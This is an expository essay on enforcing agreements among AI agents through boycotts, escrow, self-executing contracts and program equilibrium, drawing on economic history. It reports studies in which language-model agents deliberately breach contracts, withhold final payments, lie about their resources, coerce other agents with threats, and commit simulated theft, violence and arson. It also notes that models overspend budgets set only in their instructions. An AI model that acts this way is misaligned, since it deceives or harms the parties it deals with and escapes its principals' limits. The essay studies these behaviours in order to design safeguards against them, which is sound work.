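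| Publish the breach | Yes, if breaches usually stay private | No, if the report is true and not confidential | Yes, if others then avoid Builder | No |
| Keep Builder's deposit | No, if defaulters usually lose deposits | No, if Builder agreed to the terms | Yes | No |
| Lock a machine lent to Builder | Yes, if it is usually available | No, if the loan allows it | No | No |
| Push Builder away from the bricks (self-defence) | No, if owners usually resist | No, if the force is proportionate | Yes | Yes |
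| Seize power from Builder's store | Yes, unless this is the usual penalty | Yes, unless something authorises it | Yes | Only if Archivist breaks in |

If the losses are of similar size, the responses below run roughly from least to most coercive. Refusing to trade leaves Builder with everything it owns and free to deal with others. Publishing the breach may drive those others away. Keeping the deposit takes something Builder owned but chose to put at risk. A lock stops work already under way, whatever Builder decides. Self-defence uses direct force, but only until the attack ends. Seizure takes something Builder never put at risk, and does so after the danger has passed.

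This ranking measures how coercive a response is, not whether it is justified. As Kiener notes, a police officer who orders a gunman to drop his weapon is using a threat, though a legitimate one. Self-defence also ranks as highly coercive, although it may be the easiest response to justify.

Publishing needs its own rule because the threat of it can be used for blackmail. Archivist may be entitled to report the breach, but if it offers to stay silent in return for power, it uses a legitimate act to extract something unrelated. This is a problem for the legal scholar Mitchell Berman's view that a threat is wrong only if carrying it out would be wrong. Anderson also argues against this view in *On the Immorality of Threatening*, on the grounds that a bluff threat can be worse than a false warning of the same harm from another source. A protocol could avoid the blackmail problem by recording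 every confirmed breach automatically, so that nobody could demand something in return for silence.

A boycott can do more harm than responses ranked as more severe. Suppose Builder needs 10 hours of power a day to keep running. It generates 4 and buys 3 from each of three neighbours, for a total of 13. If one neighbour stops selling, Builder still has the 10 hours it needs, but if all three stop, it shuts down. Each neighbour has only refused to trade, the mildest response in the table, but together they have done far more harm than seizing 20 hours from a full store would. John Stuart Mill made a similar comparison when he wrote that people might as well be in prison as be excluded from earning their bread.

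This boycott is not coercion under the usual tests. Builder had no right to the neighbours' power, and without the neighbours it would still have only 4 hours. The answer changes if the neighbours have also claimed every place where Builder could put another generator. The philosopher David Zimmerman imagined an employer who offers starvation wages to someone stranded on an island while preventing anyone there from building boats. He thought the offer was coercive because the employer was blocking the alternatives.

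Motive is not much help either, since each neighbour can say that it merely distrusts Builder, and the register cannot check. A better rule would depend on the boycott's combined effect. It might exempt enough power from the boycott to keep Builder running, or end the boycott once Builder pays compensation. As Hale would have pointed out, an exemption that forced a neighbour to sell would put pressure on that neighbour, so the members should agree to it beforehand.

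### What authorises a punishment

Szabo left open what would authorise his robots to punish a trespass. If Builder takes Archivist's bricks and Archivist seizes 20 hours of power in response, sensors record two boundary crossings, but nothing in the recordings makes one a breach and the other a penalty.

When Builder joins the protocol, it can give the other members a power, in Hohfeld's sense, to take up to 20 hours from its store after a confirmed breach. Because Builder agreed to this in advance, the seizure does not violate its rights, though it is still coercive in Anderson's sense. Builder must not be able to withdraw its consent after breaking a rule, or the power would be useless. It could be free to leave after a notice period but would remain liable for what it did as a member.

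The consent covers only what its terms describe. Locke argued that an officer who may arrest someone in the street becomes no better than a robber if he breaks into the person's house to do it. Similarly, permission to take 20 hours of power does not allow Archivist to take 30, or to wipe Builder's memory. The terms should also specify who confirms the breach and what Archivist owes if that decision is wrong.

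None of this applies to an agent that never joined. If Surveyor is not a member and takes the bricks, Archivist and Builder cannot authorise a seizure by agreeing between themselves, just as they could not agree to sell Surveyor's property. They can still refuse to trade with Surveyor, publish what it did and lock their own machines, because none of these requires Surveyor's permission. Self-defence does not depend on membership either, though it is hard to justify against an agent that could not have known where the boundary was.

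Seizure needs some other basis, and Immanuel Kant offered one. He argued that rights remain provisional where no judge can settle disputes, so each person may force the others to enter a common legal order. On this view, Archivist and Builder could compel Surveyor to join their protocol. But if Surveyor already belonged to a different protocol, that protocol's members could use the same argument to compel Archivist and Builder to join theirs.

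## Enforcement by refusing to deal

Archivist and Builder can refuse to deal even with an agent that never joined their protocol, but a single refusal is often too weak to change anyone's behaviour. A protocol without police therefore depends on a collective boycott, in which many agents each decide to refuse to deal with a party that broke the rules. *What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2011) sets out when such a boycott can succeed without a central enforcer.

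### Two buyers and one seller

The model has two buyers, one seller and no enforcer. On the site, the buyers might be Archivist and Builder, and the seller might be Supplier. Each week, each buyer orders a crate of parts and gives Supplier 10 hours of power in advance. Supplier uses 5.5 hours of power to fill a crate. It can cheat by sending a worthless crate, which saves the 5.5 hours, and a buyer can respond by ordering nothing the following week. With a weekly discount factor of 0.9, Supplier's earnings over two weeks are as follows.

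| What happens | This week | Next week, discounted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier fills both crates | 9 | 8.1 | 17.1 |
| Supplier cheats one buyer, and only that buyer leaves | 14.5 | 4.05 | 18.55 |
| Supplier cheats one buyer, and both leave | 14.5 | 0 | 14.5 |

So Supplier will cheat if it expects to lose only its victim's business, but not if it expects to lose both buyers. In general, cheating saves the cost c, and each buyer that leaves for a week costs the seller δ(P − c), where P is the price and δ the discount factor. One boycotter fails to deter the seller and two succeed when

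δP/(1 + δ) < c < 2δP/(1 + 2δ).

Here the range is about 4.7 to 6.4. At a lower cost the victim could deter Supplier alone, and at a higher cost even two boycotters would not be enough.

The condition covers a seller that cheats one buyer at a time. If Supplier could cheat both in the same week, it would earn 20 hours, more than the 17.1 it would earn by dealing honestly, even if both buyers then left for a week. To deter this, the buyers would need to stay away for two weeks, so that Supplier would lose about 15.4 hours, more than the 11 it would gain by cheating.

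### Why the buyers need a classifier

Archivist and Builder may disagree about when Supplier has cheated. Archivist's scanners need parts with no trace of oil, while Builder doesn't mind oil but needs its crate by dawn. Hadfield and Weingast assume that each buyer has its own way of judging a delivery, which the others cannot reproduce with reasonable effort. The buyer can't send it to them in a message because it is a way of reasoning rather than a fact, and it can change as the buyer's work changes.

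If Archivist stops ordering, Builder can't tell whether Supplier broke a contract or Archivist has become fussier. Supplier can't tell which deliveries would lose it both customers rather than just one. All three therefore need a classifier, meaning a person, body or procedure that rules publicly on whether an act was a breach. Hadfield and Weingast's examples include village elders, a merchants' guild and the United States Supreme Court. The classifier also has to decide cases nobody has foreseen, so a list of past decisions would not be enough.

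### Why a buyer would join

A boycott also hurts the buyers. Suppose a crate is worth 15 hours to each of them, and Supplier gets a chance to cheat a given buyer in one week out of five. Even if nothing deters Supplier from cheating, a buyer gains an average of 0.8 × 15 − 10 = 2 hours a week, so buying is still worthwhile. The gain rises to 15 − 10 = 5 hours a week if cheating is deterred.

Suppose Supplier cheats Archivist, and Archivist stops ordering and names the classifier it is relying on. A week later, Builder must decide whether to join the boycott. If it joins, it gives up that week's 2 hours but can expect 5 hours a week afterwards, which is worth 5 × 0.9/0.1 = 45. If it keeps buying, it gets 2 hours a week, worth 20. So Builder joins even though Supplier never cheated it. In general, joining is worthwhile if the weekly chance of a breach is above (1 − δ)(V − P)/V, where V is what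 the crate is worth. Here that threshold is about 3.3%, so a seller that seldom gets the chance to cheat would not be worth boycotting.

This calculation assumes that the classifier recognises everything Builder regards as a breach, but joining is still worthwhile for Builder if the classifier recognises more than about 7% of these breaches. Archivist needs a higher share because it boycotts for two weeks, possibly alone. If Archivist thinks Builder has a 50% chance of joining, the classifier has to recognise at least 31% of what Archivist regards as breaches. Archivist can choose the classifier, but if it chooses one that doesn't count Builder's complaints as breaches, Builder will keep buying.

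After the first successful boycott, buyers must decide again at each later breach whether to join. In many models, participants keep boycotts going by punishing anyone who doesn't join, then anyone who doesn't punish those who didn't join, and so on. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, a buyer instead joins because of what others would conclude if it didn't. If Builder keeps buying after a declared breach, Archivist infers that the classifier no longer serves Builder and stops boycotting on Builder's behalf. Supplier then goes back to cheating both of them.

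This makes the boycott fragile. If a software fault caused Builder to place an order during a boycott, the order would look exactly like a change of mind. Hadfield and Weingast suggest that buyers might wait for several failed boycotts before giving up, but they do not prove this would work.

### What the rules have to be like

The model gives practical reasons for features that people usually value in law because they are fair.

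The rules have to be general, because if they penalised only oily parts, Builder would have no reason to boycott anyone. Abstract wording also helps, since whoever writes the rules can't know every buyer's needs. But the rules have to protect only the agents whose help is needed for the boycott. Hadfield and Weingast imagine a third buyer, a peasant, alongside two members of an elite who can deter the seller without him. The rules could then leave the peasant unprotected.

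The rules also have to be stable for longer than the seller needs. The seller only has to know that the rules won't change between packing a crate and hearing whether it was acceptable. The buyers give up trade now to get better deliveries over many later weeks, so they need to expect the rules to last that long.

The process has to be open because needs change. Builder might adopt a method that requires parts packed in a new way. It will keep supporting the classifier only if it can explain the change and expect to be heard.

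Finally, the reasoning has to be impersonal, so the answer doesn't depend on who applies the rules. Archivist can't offer its own judgment as the standard, because Builder couldn't predict or trust it. When the rules allow more than one reading, one body must have the final word, or Archivist and Builder may boycott on different occasions.

Some of these requirements are better supported than others. Generality follows from the model, at least for the agents whose help is necessary. Hadfield and Weingast assumed stability and clarity from the start, and argued informally for openness and impersonality. In a later review, *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014), they wrote that only an institution with such features can sustain the arrangement. The original model doesn't establish a claim that strong. A somewhat biased classifier might survive if each buyer still did better with it than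 without it.

### The Law Merchant

In Hadfield and Weingast's model, everyone sees every delivery. An earlier paper, *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990), models traders who never meet the same partner twice and know nothing about a new partner's past. The Champagne fairs and the Law Merchant inspired the model. The fairs were a cycle of markets in what is now north-eastern France that dominated European trade in the thirteenth century, and the Law Merchant was the set of commercial rules that merchants are said to have developed for themselves.

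The central figure is a judge who keeps records but has no power to enforce anything. Each deal has up to five steps.

1. Each trader can pay the judge to look up whether the other has an unpaid judgment, and refuses to trade if it does.
2. They trade, and either may cheat.
3. A victim can complain, at its own expense, but only if it made the enquiry first.
4. If the complaint is true, the judge awards damages. The cheater can refuse to pay.
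5. The judge records any unpaid award, where the cheater's next partner will find it.

Each step gives someone a self-interested reason to do something that benefits everyone. Traders enquire because they could not complain otherwise, victims complain to get damages, and cheaters pay the damages to keep trading.

The system can work even when the temptation to cheat is large. In one of the paper's examples, an honest deal earns each trader 1, cheating an honest partner earns 7, and an enquiry costs a third of the honest profit. Half of any payment is lost in transferring it, and the discount factor is 0.9. Future honest trade is worth (1 − 1/3) × 0.9/0.1 = 6, the same as the extra profit from cheating (7 − 1). An award that costs the cheater 6 is therefore just large enough to deter cheating, and the cheater still has reason to pay it to keep trading. The victim receives 3, which covers the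 assumed cost of complaining.

The judge could abuse this position by demanding a bribe from an honest trader and threatening to report a false debt if the trader refuses. Milgrom and colleagues found an equilibrium in which traders refuse to pay, because anyone who pays once can expect more demands, and the judge only loses fees by making threats. In the example above, this defence works only if cheating earns no more than about 6.3. They thought it would be harder to stop judges from taking bribes to hide real debts.

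Historians dispute whether the fairs worked like this. *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?* (Edwards and Ogilvie, 2011) found extensive public enforcement. The counts of Champagne ran four levels of courts and, by the 1170s, had appointed wardens for the fairs. By the 1260s the wardens could confiscate goods, fine merchants and imprison them. Town and church courts competed for the same cases. Truth on the Market's *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast* adds that some researchers doubt whether the Law Merchant ever existed as a legal code.

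Milgrom and colleagues acknowledged that a local lord might appoint the judges and that the fairs could jail a cheat who was still there. They wanted to explain how anyone could make a merchant pay after he had left. But Edwards and Ogilvie found that public authorities helped enforce payment in these cases too. In 1292, for example, Florentine merchants recovered a debt from a Venetian by getting their city to put pressure on the court in Venice.

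Refusing to deal still mattered at the fairs, but a ruler often ordered it. When robbers from Piacenza kidnapped merchants on their way to Champagne in the 1240s, the count threatened to ban all Piacenzan merchants from the fairs unless the victims received compensation. The fairs are therefore weak evidence that boycotts can replace courts, though they suggest that the threat of exclusion can extend a court's power beyond its territory.

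### The Maghribi traders

The other well-known case is the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who traded around the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. They relied on agents in distant ports, who could steal the goods or lie about the sale price. The economic historian Avner Greif argued that agents stayed honest mainly because cheating one merchant would lose them the business of the whole group.

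In *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, Edwards and Ogilvie countered that none of Greif's examples shows such a coalition existed. In their view, the traders used the legal system to enforce agreements, and informal pressure worked only within a smaller circle of trusted associates.

Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, replied that he had never denied that the traders used courts. He argued that the question was whether courts could make an agent abroad keep his word, and that the sources used by his critics, Edwards and Ogilvie, contained only four disputes of this kind in Jewish courts and none in Muslim ones. By then, Edwards and Ogilvie held that the surviving documents were too biased a sample to measure how important the courts were. Greif also thought that courts supported the boycotts by making cheating public and helping to define it, a role in which they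 acted as a classifier.

The two sides disagree most sharply over the trader Abūn ben Sadaqa, whom others accused of embezzling another merchant's money. According to Greif, merchants as far away as Sicily stopped dealing with him. Edwards and Ogilvie thought the accusation came up in a court of law, but Greif replied that the word translated as "court" could mean any place where people gathered. Abūn eventually cleared his name but had little success rebuilding his business. If the boycott began with gossip, it is a poor model for a protocol, because the punishment came before any judgment and continued after he was cleared.

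*Contract Governance in Small-World Networks* (Bernstein, 2019) examines more than 200 of the merchants' letters and supports part of Greif's position. Bernstein describes close clusters of traders linked by a few people who belonged to more than one cluster. News of cheating could travel through these links, so reputation might have supported trade with little or no use of public courts. If Bernstein is right, agents on many sites could share a reputation system without all knowing each other.

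### What AI agents would need

An AI agent that cheats can be harder to recognise later than a merchant who cheated at a fair, because it can restart without its memories, run as a thousand copies, or return under a new name. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (Chugh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) proposes software to manage an agent's dealings with others, including records of who did what. Each agent signs its messages so that others can check who sent them and which known person or organisation the agent acts for. It also keeps a signed record of every conversation in a form that reveals later tampering. If something goes wrong, institutions can inspect the records and revoke an offender's access, and other agents' software then blocks its messages.

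This is close to an automated collective boycott. Joining would be the default, so fewer agents would leave enforcement to others, but whoever can revoke access would have great power. Chugh and colleagues leave the choice of policies to future work. The protocol's rules on collective decisions should settle who appoints the classifier.

A signature proves who sent a message, but not that the message is true. If Supplier signs a message saying that a crate has arrived, Archivist would still need a receipt from the delivery robot, or a sensor reading that Supplier can't alter, to confirm it. Some breaches also can't be detected from a single conversation. In one of Chugh and colleagues' tests, several students' agents each asked a professor's agent about a different weekday, so that an adversary could piece together the whole week's calendar. The professor's agent gave out its availability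 and named the events in every run. Each request looked harmless, so noticing the pattern would have required comparing the conversations, which a monitor can do only if it is allowed to read them.

Records must survive a restart, so an agent's own memory can't hold the only copy. If Supplier's operator wipes that memory, the register should still show the unpaid debt. If an agent exists for only one task, its record should belong to the long-term owner responsible for its debts.

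If each copy of Supplier inherits a good record but answers only for what it does itself, the owner can keep nine copies honest and use the tenth to cheat. Counting a breach against all of the owner's copies prevents this. Counting it against every copy of the same model would go too far, because thousands of unrelated owners may use that model. The record might still show which model was involved, in case a fault in the model rather than an owner's decision caused the breach.

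Refusing to deal also fails to deter a supplier that can take a new name for free. Suppose Supplier cheats one buyer and comes back the next week as "Provider". Neither buyer recognises it, so it earns 14.5 + 8.1 = 22.6 hours instead of the 17.1 it would earn honestly. A fee of at least 6.1 hours for the new name, due the following week, would remove the gain, but honest newcomers would have to pay it too, and it is more than the profit on a crate. A protocol could instead tie every name to a verified owner, although an owner that can cheaply set up new companies would escape this too. A third option is to limit newcomers to small orders until they have a record, which makes a new name less useful to a cheat but also slows down honest traders.

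### Where boycotts fail

Even with good records, a boycott may punish an innocent party. Hadfield and Weingast excluded this case by assuming that a satisfied buyer never sets off a boycott. Without that assumption, Supplier might give Archivist up to 8.1 hours not to make a false complaint, because Supplier would lose that much if both buyers boycotted it. AI agents may be easy to pressure this way. Chugh and colleagues had a student's agent threaten to report a professor for discrimination unless the professor's agent rearranged an existing commitment. The threat worked in 30% of runs when every agent used OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and in 10% when one agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

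Agents also believed false reports. When a dishonest agent claimed that another appointment had been cancelled, the deception worked in every run with GPT-5.4 alone and in 20 to 30% of runs with mixed models. This may be partly because the researchers had refined the attacks on the GPT-5.4 group. A classifier should therefore hear the accused before anyone joins a boycott, and a party that complains in bad faith should owe compensation. Corrections should reach everyone who received the accusation, which might have helped Abūn.

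Even an accurate record can be unjust if it leaves out the cause of a breach. In 1297, French royal officials seized the goods of Flemish merchants at the Champagne fairs. According to Edwards and Ogilvie, merchants who then could not make their promised payments were banned from the fairs until they paid.

Buyers can also form a cartel and use a boycott to fix prices. Archivist and Builder might get the classifier to treat any price above 6 hours as a breach. The requirement of generality would not protect Supplier, because the boycott doesn't need Supplier's help. If Supplier had no other customers, it would have to accept the price or lose the business. But at that price, Supplier would lose only 0.9 hours if both buyers boycotted it for a week, so it would do better to send worthless crates. The buyers could therefore push the price down only to about 8.6 hours before the threat of a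 boycott stopped protecting them. Supplier would still lose nearly a third of its profit, so the protocol should limit boycotts to breaches of published rules and give sellers a say in those rules.

Larger groups also create an incentive to free-ride. If a third agent buys from Supplier and any two buyers are enough for an effective boycott, each would prefer that the other two do it. Hadfield and Weingast did not model this case, but they expected some agents to join anyway, because failing to join would make the others doubt that the boycott could last.

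Some parties are too valuable to boycott. Joining was worth 45 hours to Builder and staying out was worth 20, so Builder could bear up to 25 hours of extra damage from a week without parts. If the missing parts would let a roof collapse and cause more damage than that, Builder would keep buying, and Supplier, knowing this, could cheat. A stock of spare parts or a second supplier would make the threat of a boycott credible again. The protocol could also let buyers boycott luxuries while still buying essentials, but this would hurt Supplier less.

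A boycott won't deter a party that needs no trade, however many agents join. Suppose Builder makes its own power and parts and takes bricks from Archivist's halls. If the other agents refuse to deal with it, it loses only deals it didn't need. Nor will a boycott deter a seller that can immediately replace every customer it loses. To deter such a party, the protocol would have to put something else at risk, such as a deposit the party paid before it became self-sufficient.

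## Contracts that enforce themselves

A deposit can restrain a party that doesn't need to trade, because someone else already holds what that party would lose. Suppose Supplier must leave a deposit with a neutral third party for every crate it sells. Selling a worthless crate saves Supplier 5.5 hours of power. If buyers can prove every fraudulent sale, a deposit of 6 hours makes cheating unprofitable, whether or not anyone joins a boycott. If they can prove only half of them, the deposit has to be more than 11 hours.

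Lawyers call this arrangement escrow. A program can replace the third party if it controls the thing at stake. A self-executing contract is an agreement written as a program that carries out its terms. It can hold a deposit, transfer power when a condition comes true, or cut off access when a term ends. Unlike in a boycott, where buyers must decide whether punishing a breach is worthwhile, nobody has to make that decision after the breach.

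### One contract from day 0 to day 20

Archivist's promise about the bricks could be made into a self-enforcing contract. Builder was to prop the roof by day 10, which takes 15 hours of its power, and Archivist was to clear the bricks by day 20. The bricks are worth 25 hours to Builder. The contract needs a battery that neither agent can drain alone, electronic locks on the hall and a loading bay, and a few sensors.

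1. On day 0, both agents sign the same program. Archivist moves 25 hours of power into the battery, and Builder's robots get a key to the hall that works until the end of day 10.
2. On day 8, Builder props the roof, and sensors under the props report that they are carrying its weight. If no such report arrived by the end of day 10, the program would return the power to Archivist and the contract would end.
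3. At the end of day 10, the key stops working, so Builder can't come back for the bricks before Archivist has scanned them.
4. Archivist scans the bricks and moves them to the loading bay.
5. On day 20, the program reads a scale in the bay. If the bricks are there, it returns the 25 hours to Archivist and unlocks the bay for Builder. If they aren't, it sends the 25 hours to Builder.

Builder ends up 10 hours ahead in either case. Archivist can still demand another 24 hours of power once the props are up, but Builder has no reason to agree, because it collects the deposit if Archivist leaves the bricks where they are. The disadvantage is that Archivist can't use 25 hours of power for 20 days, even if it always meant to keep its word. An agent with no power to spare couldn't make the deal.

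The key that stops working is a simple case of access that expires. Ye and Tan extend the idea to everything an agent uses on a job. Their contracts begin as drafts, become active, and end as fulfilled, violated, expired or terminated from outside. If the agent hires others, their budgets come out of its own. For example, a contractor that has 40 hours of power for a scan and gives 25 to one helper has at most 15 left for itself and any other helpers. Ye and Tan cite evidence that language models often exceed a tight budget when it is stated only in their instructions, which is a reason to have separate software cut them off.

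### Programs that read each other's code

Two agents can sometimes cooperate without a deposit if each can read the program that will act for the other. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced this idea in 2004 and called it program equilibrium. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) describes an open-source game as one in which each player submits a program instead of choosing an action, and each program receives the other's source code before it acts. The two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

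In a single day of the raiding game, mutual restraint gives each agent 3 and mutual raiding gives each 1. Archivist submits this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, keep to your share. Otherwise, raid." If Builder submits the same program, each gets 3. If Builder submits anything else, Archivist's program raids, and Builder gets at most 1. So restraint is an equilibrium even though the agents meet only once and nobody collects a penalty. As in the repeated game, though, two programs that always raid are also in equilibrium.

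The comparison is brittle. If Builder's copy contains one extra space, the programs raid each other. A more tolerant program would have to predict what the other program will do, which is hard. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs played a prisoner's dilemma with access to each other's code. Analysing the code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it. The organisers of a later tournament gave each program a safe way to simulate its opponent, but two programs that each wait for a simulation of the other may never decide.

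Language models may make the approach more practical. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* reports that models wrote programs that parse an opponent's code and adapt to it. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, players submit strategies in ordinary prose instead of code, and a language model interprets them. Formatting differences such as an extra space no longer matter, but the result depends on how the model interprets the text.

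Reading the code is also useless if it isn't the code that runs. Builder could publish the peaceful program and run its robots on a different one. To prevent this, both agents would have to let a machine they trust run the two programs and control the gates between their halls. Archivist also couldn't learn much by reading Builder itself if Builder is a large neural network. It could only read a small program that Builder had chosen to act for it.

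### What binding payments can achieve in theory

A contract can also leave every action open to the agents and change only the rewards for taking them. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022; journal version Haupt et al., 2024) studies such contracts for agents that learn by trial and error from rewards. One agent proposes a rule for transferring reward between agents, depending on the situation and on what each agent does. The rule takes effect only if every agent accepts it, and the transfers then happen automatically.

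Their simplest example is a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each agent −1 and mutual defection gives each −2. A lone defector gets 0 and its victim −3. The contract makes a defector pay 1.5 to the other agent. Each agent then does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. It gets −1 instead of −1.5 if the other cooperates, and −1.5 instead of −2 if the other defects. Both agents accept the contract because without it they would both defect and get −2.

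The theorem generalises this to any game in which the situation changes as the agents act and everyone can see the current situation. If the agents can propose a wide enough range of transfers, every equilibrium without empty threats gives the highest possible total reward. The proof is based on what the proposer can get.

- The others will reject any contract that leaves them worse off than having none. So the proposer can get at most the highest possible total, minus what the others would get without a contract.
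- Some contract gives the proposer exactly this amount, by penalising every departure from the best joint plan and adding a payment on signing.
- The proposer chooses such a contract, so the agents follow the best joint plan.

In the example, the highest total is −2 and the other agent would get −2 without a contract, so the proposer can get 0 by taking 1 from the other agent for signing. The other agent is then no better or worse off than without a contract, and the proposer keeps the whole gain. Christoffersen and colleagues acknowledge that this may be unfair, though it wouldn't matter for a fleet of robots with one owner.

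They also trained groups of two, four and eight agents in several simulated games. One was an orchard with a polluted river, like Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's. Contracts let an agent that wanted apples pay another agent for each square of river it cleaned. Agents trained with a method designed for such contracts did about as well as, or better than, a single controller that chose everyone's actions and trained for the same number of steps.

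The theorem fits Archivist and Builder less well than it fits these agents. It adds up the agents' rewards and lets one agent transfer reward to another, but Archivist's points and Builder's points have no common unit. They could transfer power instead, and the result would still hold if each agent valued everything on the site at a fixed number of hours of power. It would not hold for the scans of the lost record, which no amount of power can replace for Archivist. The contract also requires a way to detect who departed from the plan, and the theorem assumes that nobody can break the contract, but in practice both conditions depend on the equipment.

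### Contracts that language models negotiate

The learning agents chose from a fixed menu of contracts. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) let language models negotiate their own terms. In July 2026 they released CT-Bench, a two-player game on a board of 16 squares. The start and goal are green, and the remaining squares are half red and half blue. To enter a square, a player must give up a chip of the same colour. One player starts with only red chips and the other with only blue, plus two green chips each. A player that reaches the goal scores 20 points, plus 5 for each chip left over. A player that doesn't reach it scores nothing.

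In the main version, players can't swap chips. They can only promise to pay for some of each other's later moves, and they can break these promises. Wyse and colleagues told the models to be selfish and tested them on 80 boards. Both players could finish alone on 20 of the boards, neither could on another 20, and only the red player could on the remaining 40.

Before moving, the players had up to eight turns to negotiate a contract. The researchers compared three types with having no contract at all.

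- In a coded contract over squares, the players list which squares each will pay for. The chips then move automatically, and a player that can't pay scores 0.
- In a natural-language contract over squares, another model rereads the negotiation at each move and decides whether the agreement covers it.
- In a coded contract over points, a player that reaches the goal automatically gives the other an agreed share of its points.

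The players' combined score, as a fraction of the highest possible score of 140, averaged 0.77 without a contract, 0.75 with natural-language contracts, and 0.89 with coded contracts over squares. Contracts over points averaged 0.78, so writing a contract as code did not guarantee a large improvement.

On boards where each player needed the other, both finished in 79% of games with coded contracts over squares, 61% without a contract and 46% with natural-language contracts. By sounding complete, the natural-language contracts seem to have stopped players from looking for the missing chips. Both types of contract covered about the same number of squares, on average slightly too few, so players still needed to make a few extra deals. With natural-language contracts they made half as many of these deals as with coded ones, and when they declined one, they usually gave the existing contract as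 the reason. Misreading by the judge does not explain the low finishing rate, because Wyse and colleagues found only 3 errors among 1,155 moves it had approved.

In games where only the red player could finish alone, the weaker blue player's average score was 68% higher with coded contracts over squares than without a contract, while the red player's score did not change significantly. This gives the red player little reason to sign. Contracts over points let the weaker player trade points for help. In one game, a red player demanded 20 points for letting the other finish, and the two settled on 18.

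Coded contracts made the most difference when one player was unreliable. When OpenAI's GPT-4.1 played the small model Qwen-3-30B without a contract, Qwen kept only 6 of its 133 promises. On boards where each player needed the other, GPT-4.1 scored an average of 0 without a contract when it moved first, and 54 with a coded contract. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 kept all 81 of its promises to GPT-4.1, and that pair's combined score fell from about 132 to 120 with coded contracts. Builder and Archivist might therefore do better with a plain promise once they have good reason to trust each other.

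The other models were Qwen-3-235B and Meta's Llama Maverick and Llama Scout. All six date from 2025 and are far behind the leading models of late 2026. Newer models may well write better contracts, but they might also be better at finding ways around them.

### How models treat contracts that nothing enforces

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested three stronger models: Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol. These were leading or recent models in mid-2026, though their makers had released newer ones by December. In the paper's test, ContractSim, a customer and a caterer agree on a contract in ordinary language, then carry it out over 11 weeks of alternating payments and deliveries. Meanwhile, ingredients change in price, spoil or go missing. The players can't renegotiate, and nothing makes them pay or deliver.

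To see how models behave towards a cooperative partner, the researchers built a program they call a rational conditional complier. It picks the most profitable plan that has at least a 95% chance of keeping the contract, assuming the other side keeps it too. If it sees the other side break the contract, it stops dealing. It resembles an agent on the site that keeps to its share until the other raids, except that it also allows for bad luck.

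How often the models broke their contracts with this partner depended on the model and its role, from 16% of games for Gemini 3.6 Flash as a caterer to 90% for GPT-5.6 Sol as a customer. GPT-5.6 Sol usually withheld the final payment after all the food had arrived, when the caterer had nothing left to withhold. The extra profit was small. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 366 as a customer, compared with 344 for the conditional complier in the same role.

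The models broke easy contracts about as often as hard ones, so these breaches were not mainly due to difficulty. A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning classed 94% of the customers' breaches as deliberate. The figure was 56% for the caterers, who had to cope with spoilage and lost deliveries.

The original instructions told the models only to maximise their own gains. Sajja and colleagues reran the games with instructions not to break the contract first, or with information about institutional incentives such as repeated dealings. Breach rates fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%. A few of the remaining breaches may have been unavoidable, since even the conditional complier broke 2.8% of its contracts as a caterer. Profits also fell, and the caterers ended up making much less than the conditional complier.

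So the models could keep contracts when told to. But Builder's owner writes Builder's instructions, and could gain by deleting the instruction to keep contracts. Archivist would never see the change. If Builder were the customer, it would be safer for Builder to put the final payment in the battery at the start, and for the program to release the power on delivery.

### Rules in simulated towns

Experiments with whole communities of agents show a similar difference between stating a rule and enforcing it. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) put ten agents in each of five simulated towns for 15 days. The rules banned theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding. These rules appeared in each town's constitution, in the agents' instructions and in the descriptions of the tools for committing these crimes, but the tools still worked. The towns differed only in which models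 ran the agents.

| Models in the town | Agents alive at the end | Crime |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Rose steadily throughout |
| A mixture of all four | 3 | Rose quickly, then levelled off |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Very little |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, all dead within four days | Frequent violence and arson |

The table gives one run for each town, but repeated runs followed the same general pattern. Under the same written rules, towns therefore ranged from no crime to constant crime. The other agents in a town also seemed to affect how an agent behaved. Agents using Grok broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in their own town, but in 0.4% in the mixed one.

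The software did enforce some limits. An agent could vote only in the town hall, for example, and no argument could change that. But a town without crime can still have a lot of dishonesty, and locking the theft tool would not have prevented the lies told in the Claude town. Agents there told others that they had no credits left and would shut down without help, when the ledger showed that they had some. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 such cases, more than in any other town.

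In *Guardrails Between Agents* (November 2026), Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin rebuilt the town and added enforcement. They used only Grok models, because the original Grok town had been so violent, and ran each town for two or three simulated days. Having every agent sign its actions made no meaningful difference by itself. When the software also blocked the four crime tools, there was no crime in any run.

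Punishment worked less well. Victims and witnesses could report a crime, and a proven report brought an immediate penalty. In the towns with signed records, 92% of reports were proven, compared with 42% where proof depended on witnesses. However, one agent, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 penalties and kept committing crimes. After half of all penalties, the same agent committed another crime within about an hour of simulated time. Anchor had instructions to create conflict, and it treated being reported as more conflict.

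This doesn't show that penalties never work on AI agents, because here even an agent that weighed the penalty carefully would have gained by offending. By the researchers' rough calculation, an act of intimidation gained an agent 80 points of influence, and a proven report lost the offender 210. Victims reported only about a third of crimes, so the expected penalty was about 69 points. But Anchor is a warning for a protocol that relies on penalties. A fine of 3 points stopped Archivist and Builder from raiding only because each wanted to keep its points.

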